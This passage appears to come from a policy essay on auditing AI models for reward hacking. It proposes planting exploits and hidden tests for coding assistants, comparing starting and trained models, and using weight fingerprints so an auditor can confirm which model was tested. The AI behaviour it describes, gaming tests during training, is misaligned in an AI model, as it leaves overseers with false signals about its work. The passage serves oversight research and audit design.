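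For a coding assistant, an auditor would probably do better to collect new tasks from programmers who agree to share them, keep some tests hidden and plant a few exploits. The auditor could run these tasks on the current and previous releases, and on other companies' models. This would show which models game the tests more, but not which reward caused it. If a company publishes the weights of both the starting model and the trained model, the auditor could also run the main comparison.

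To audit a closed model, an auditor needs the developer's help but not a copy of the weights or the users' conversations. The developer could give the auditor temporary API access to the starting model, which would be enough to run the auditor's own prompts. For prompts from real users, the developer could internally run a fixed judge supplied by the auditor, then share the counts and a random sample of outputs with personal details removed.

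The auditor would also need to know that the developer had run the right models. For the released model, the auditor could compare some of the outputs with those from the public service. The starting model has no public version, so the developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its saved weights before training continues. An inspector with access to the developer's computers could later check that the model used in the audit matched the fingerprint.
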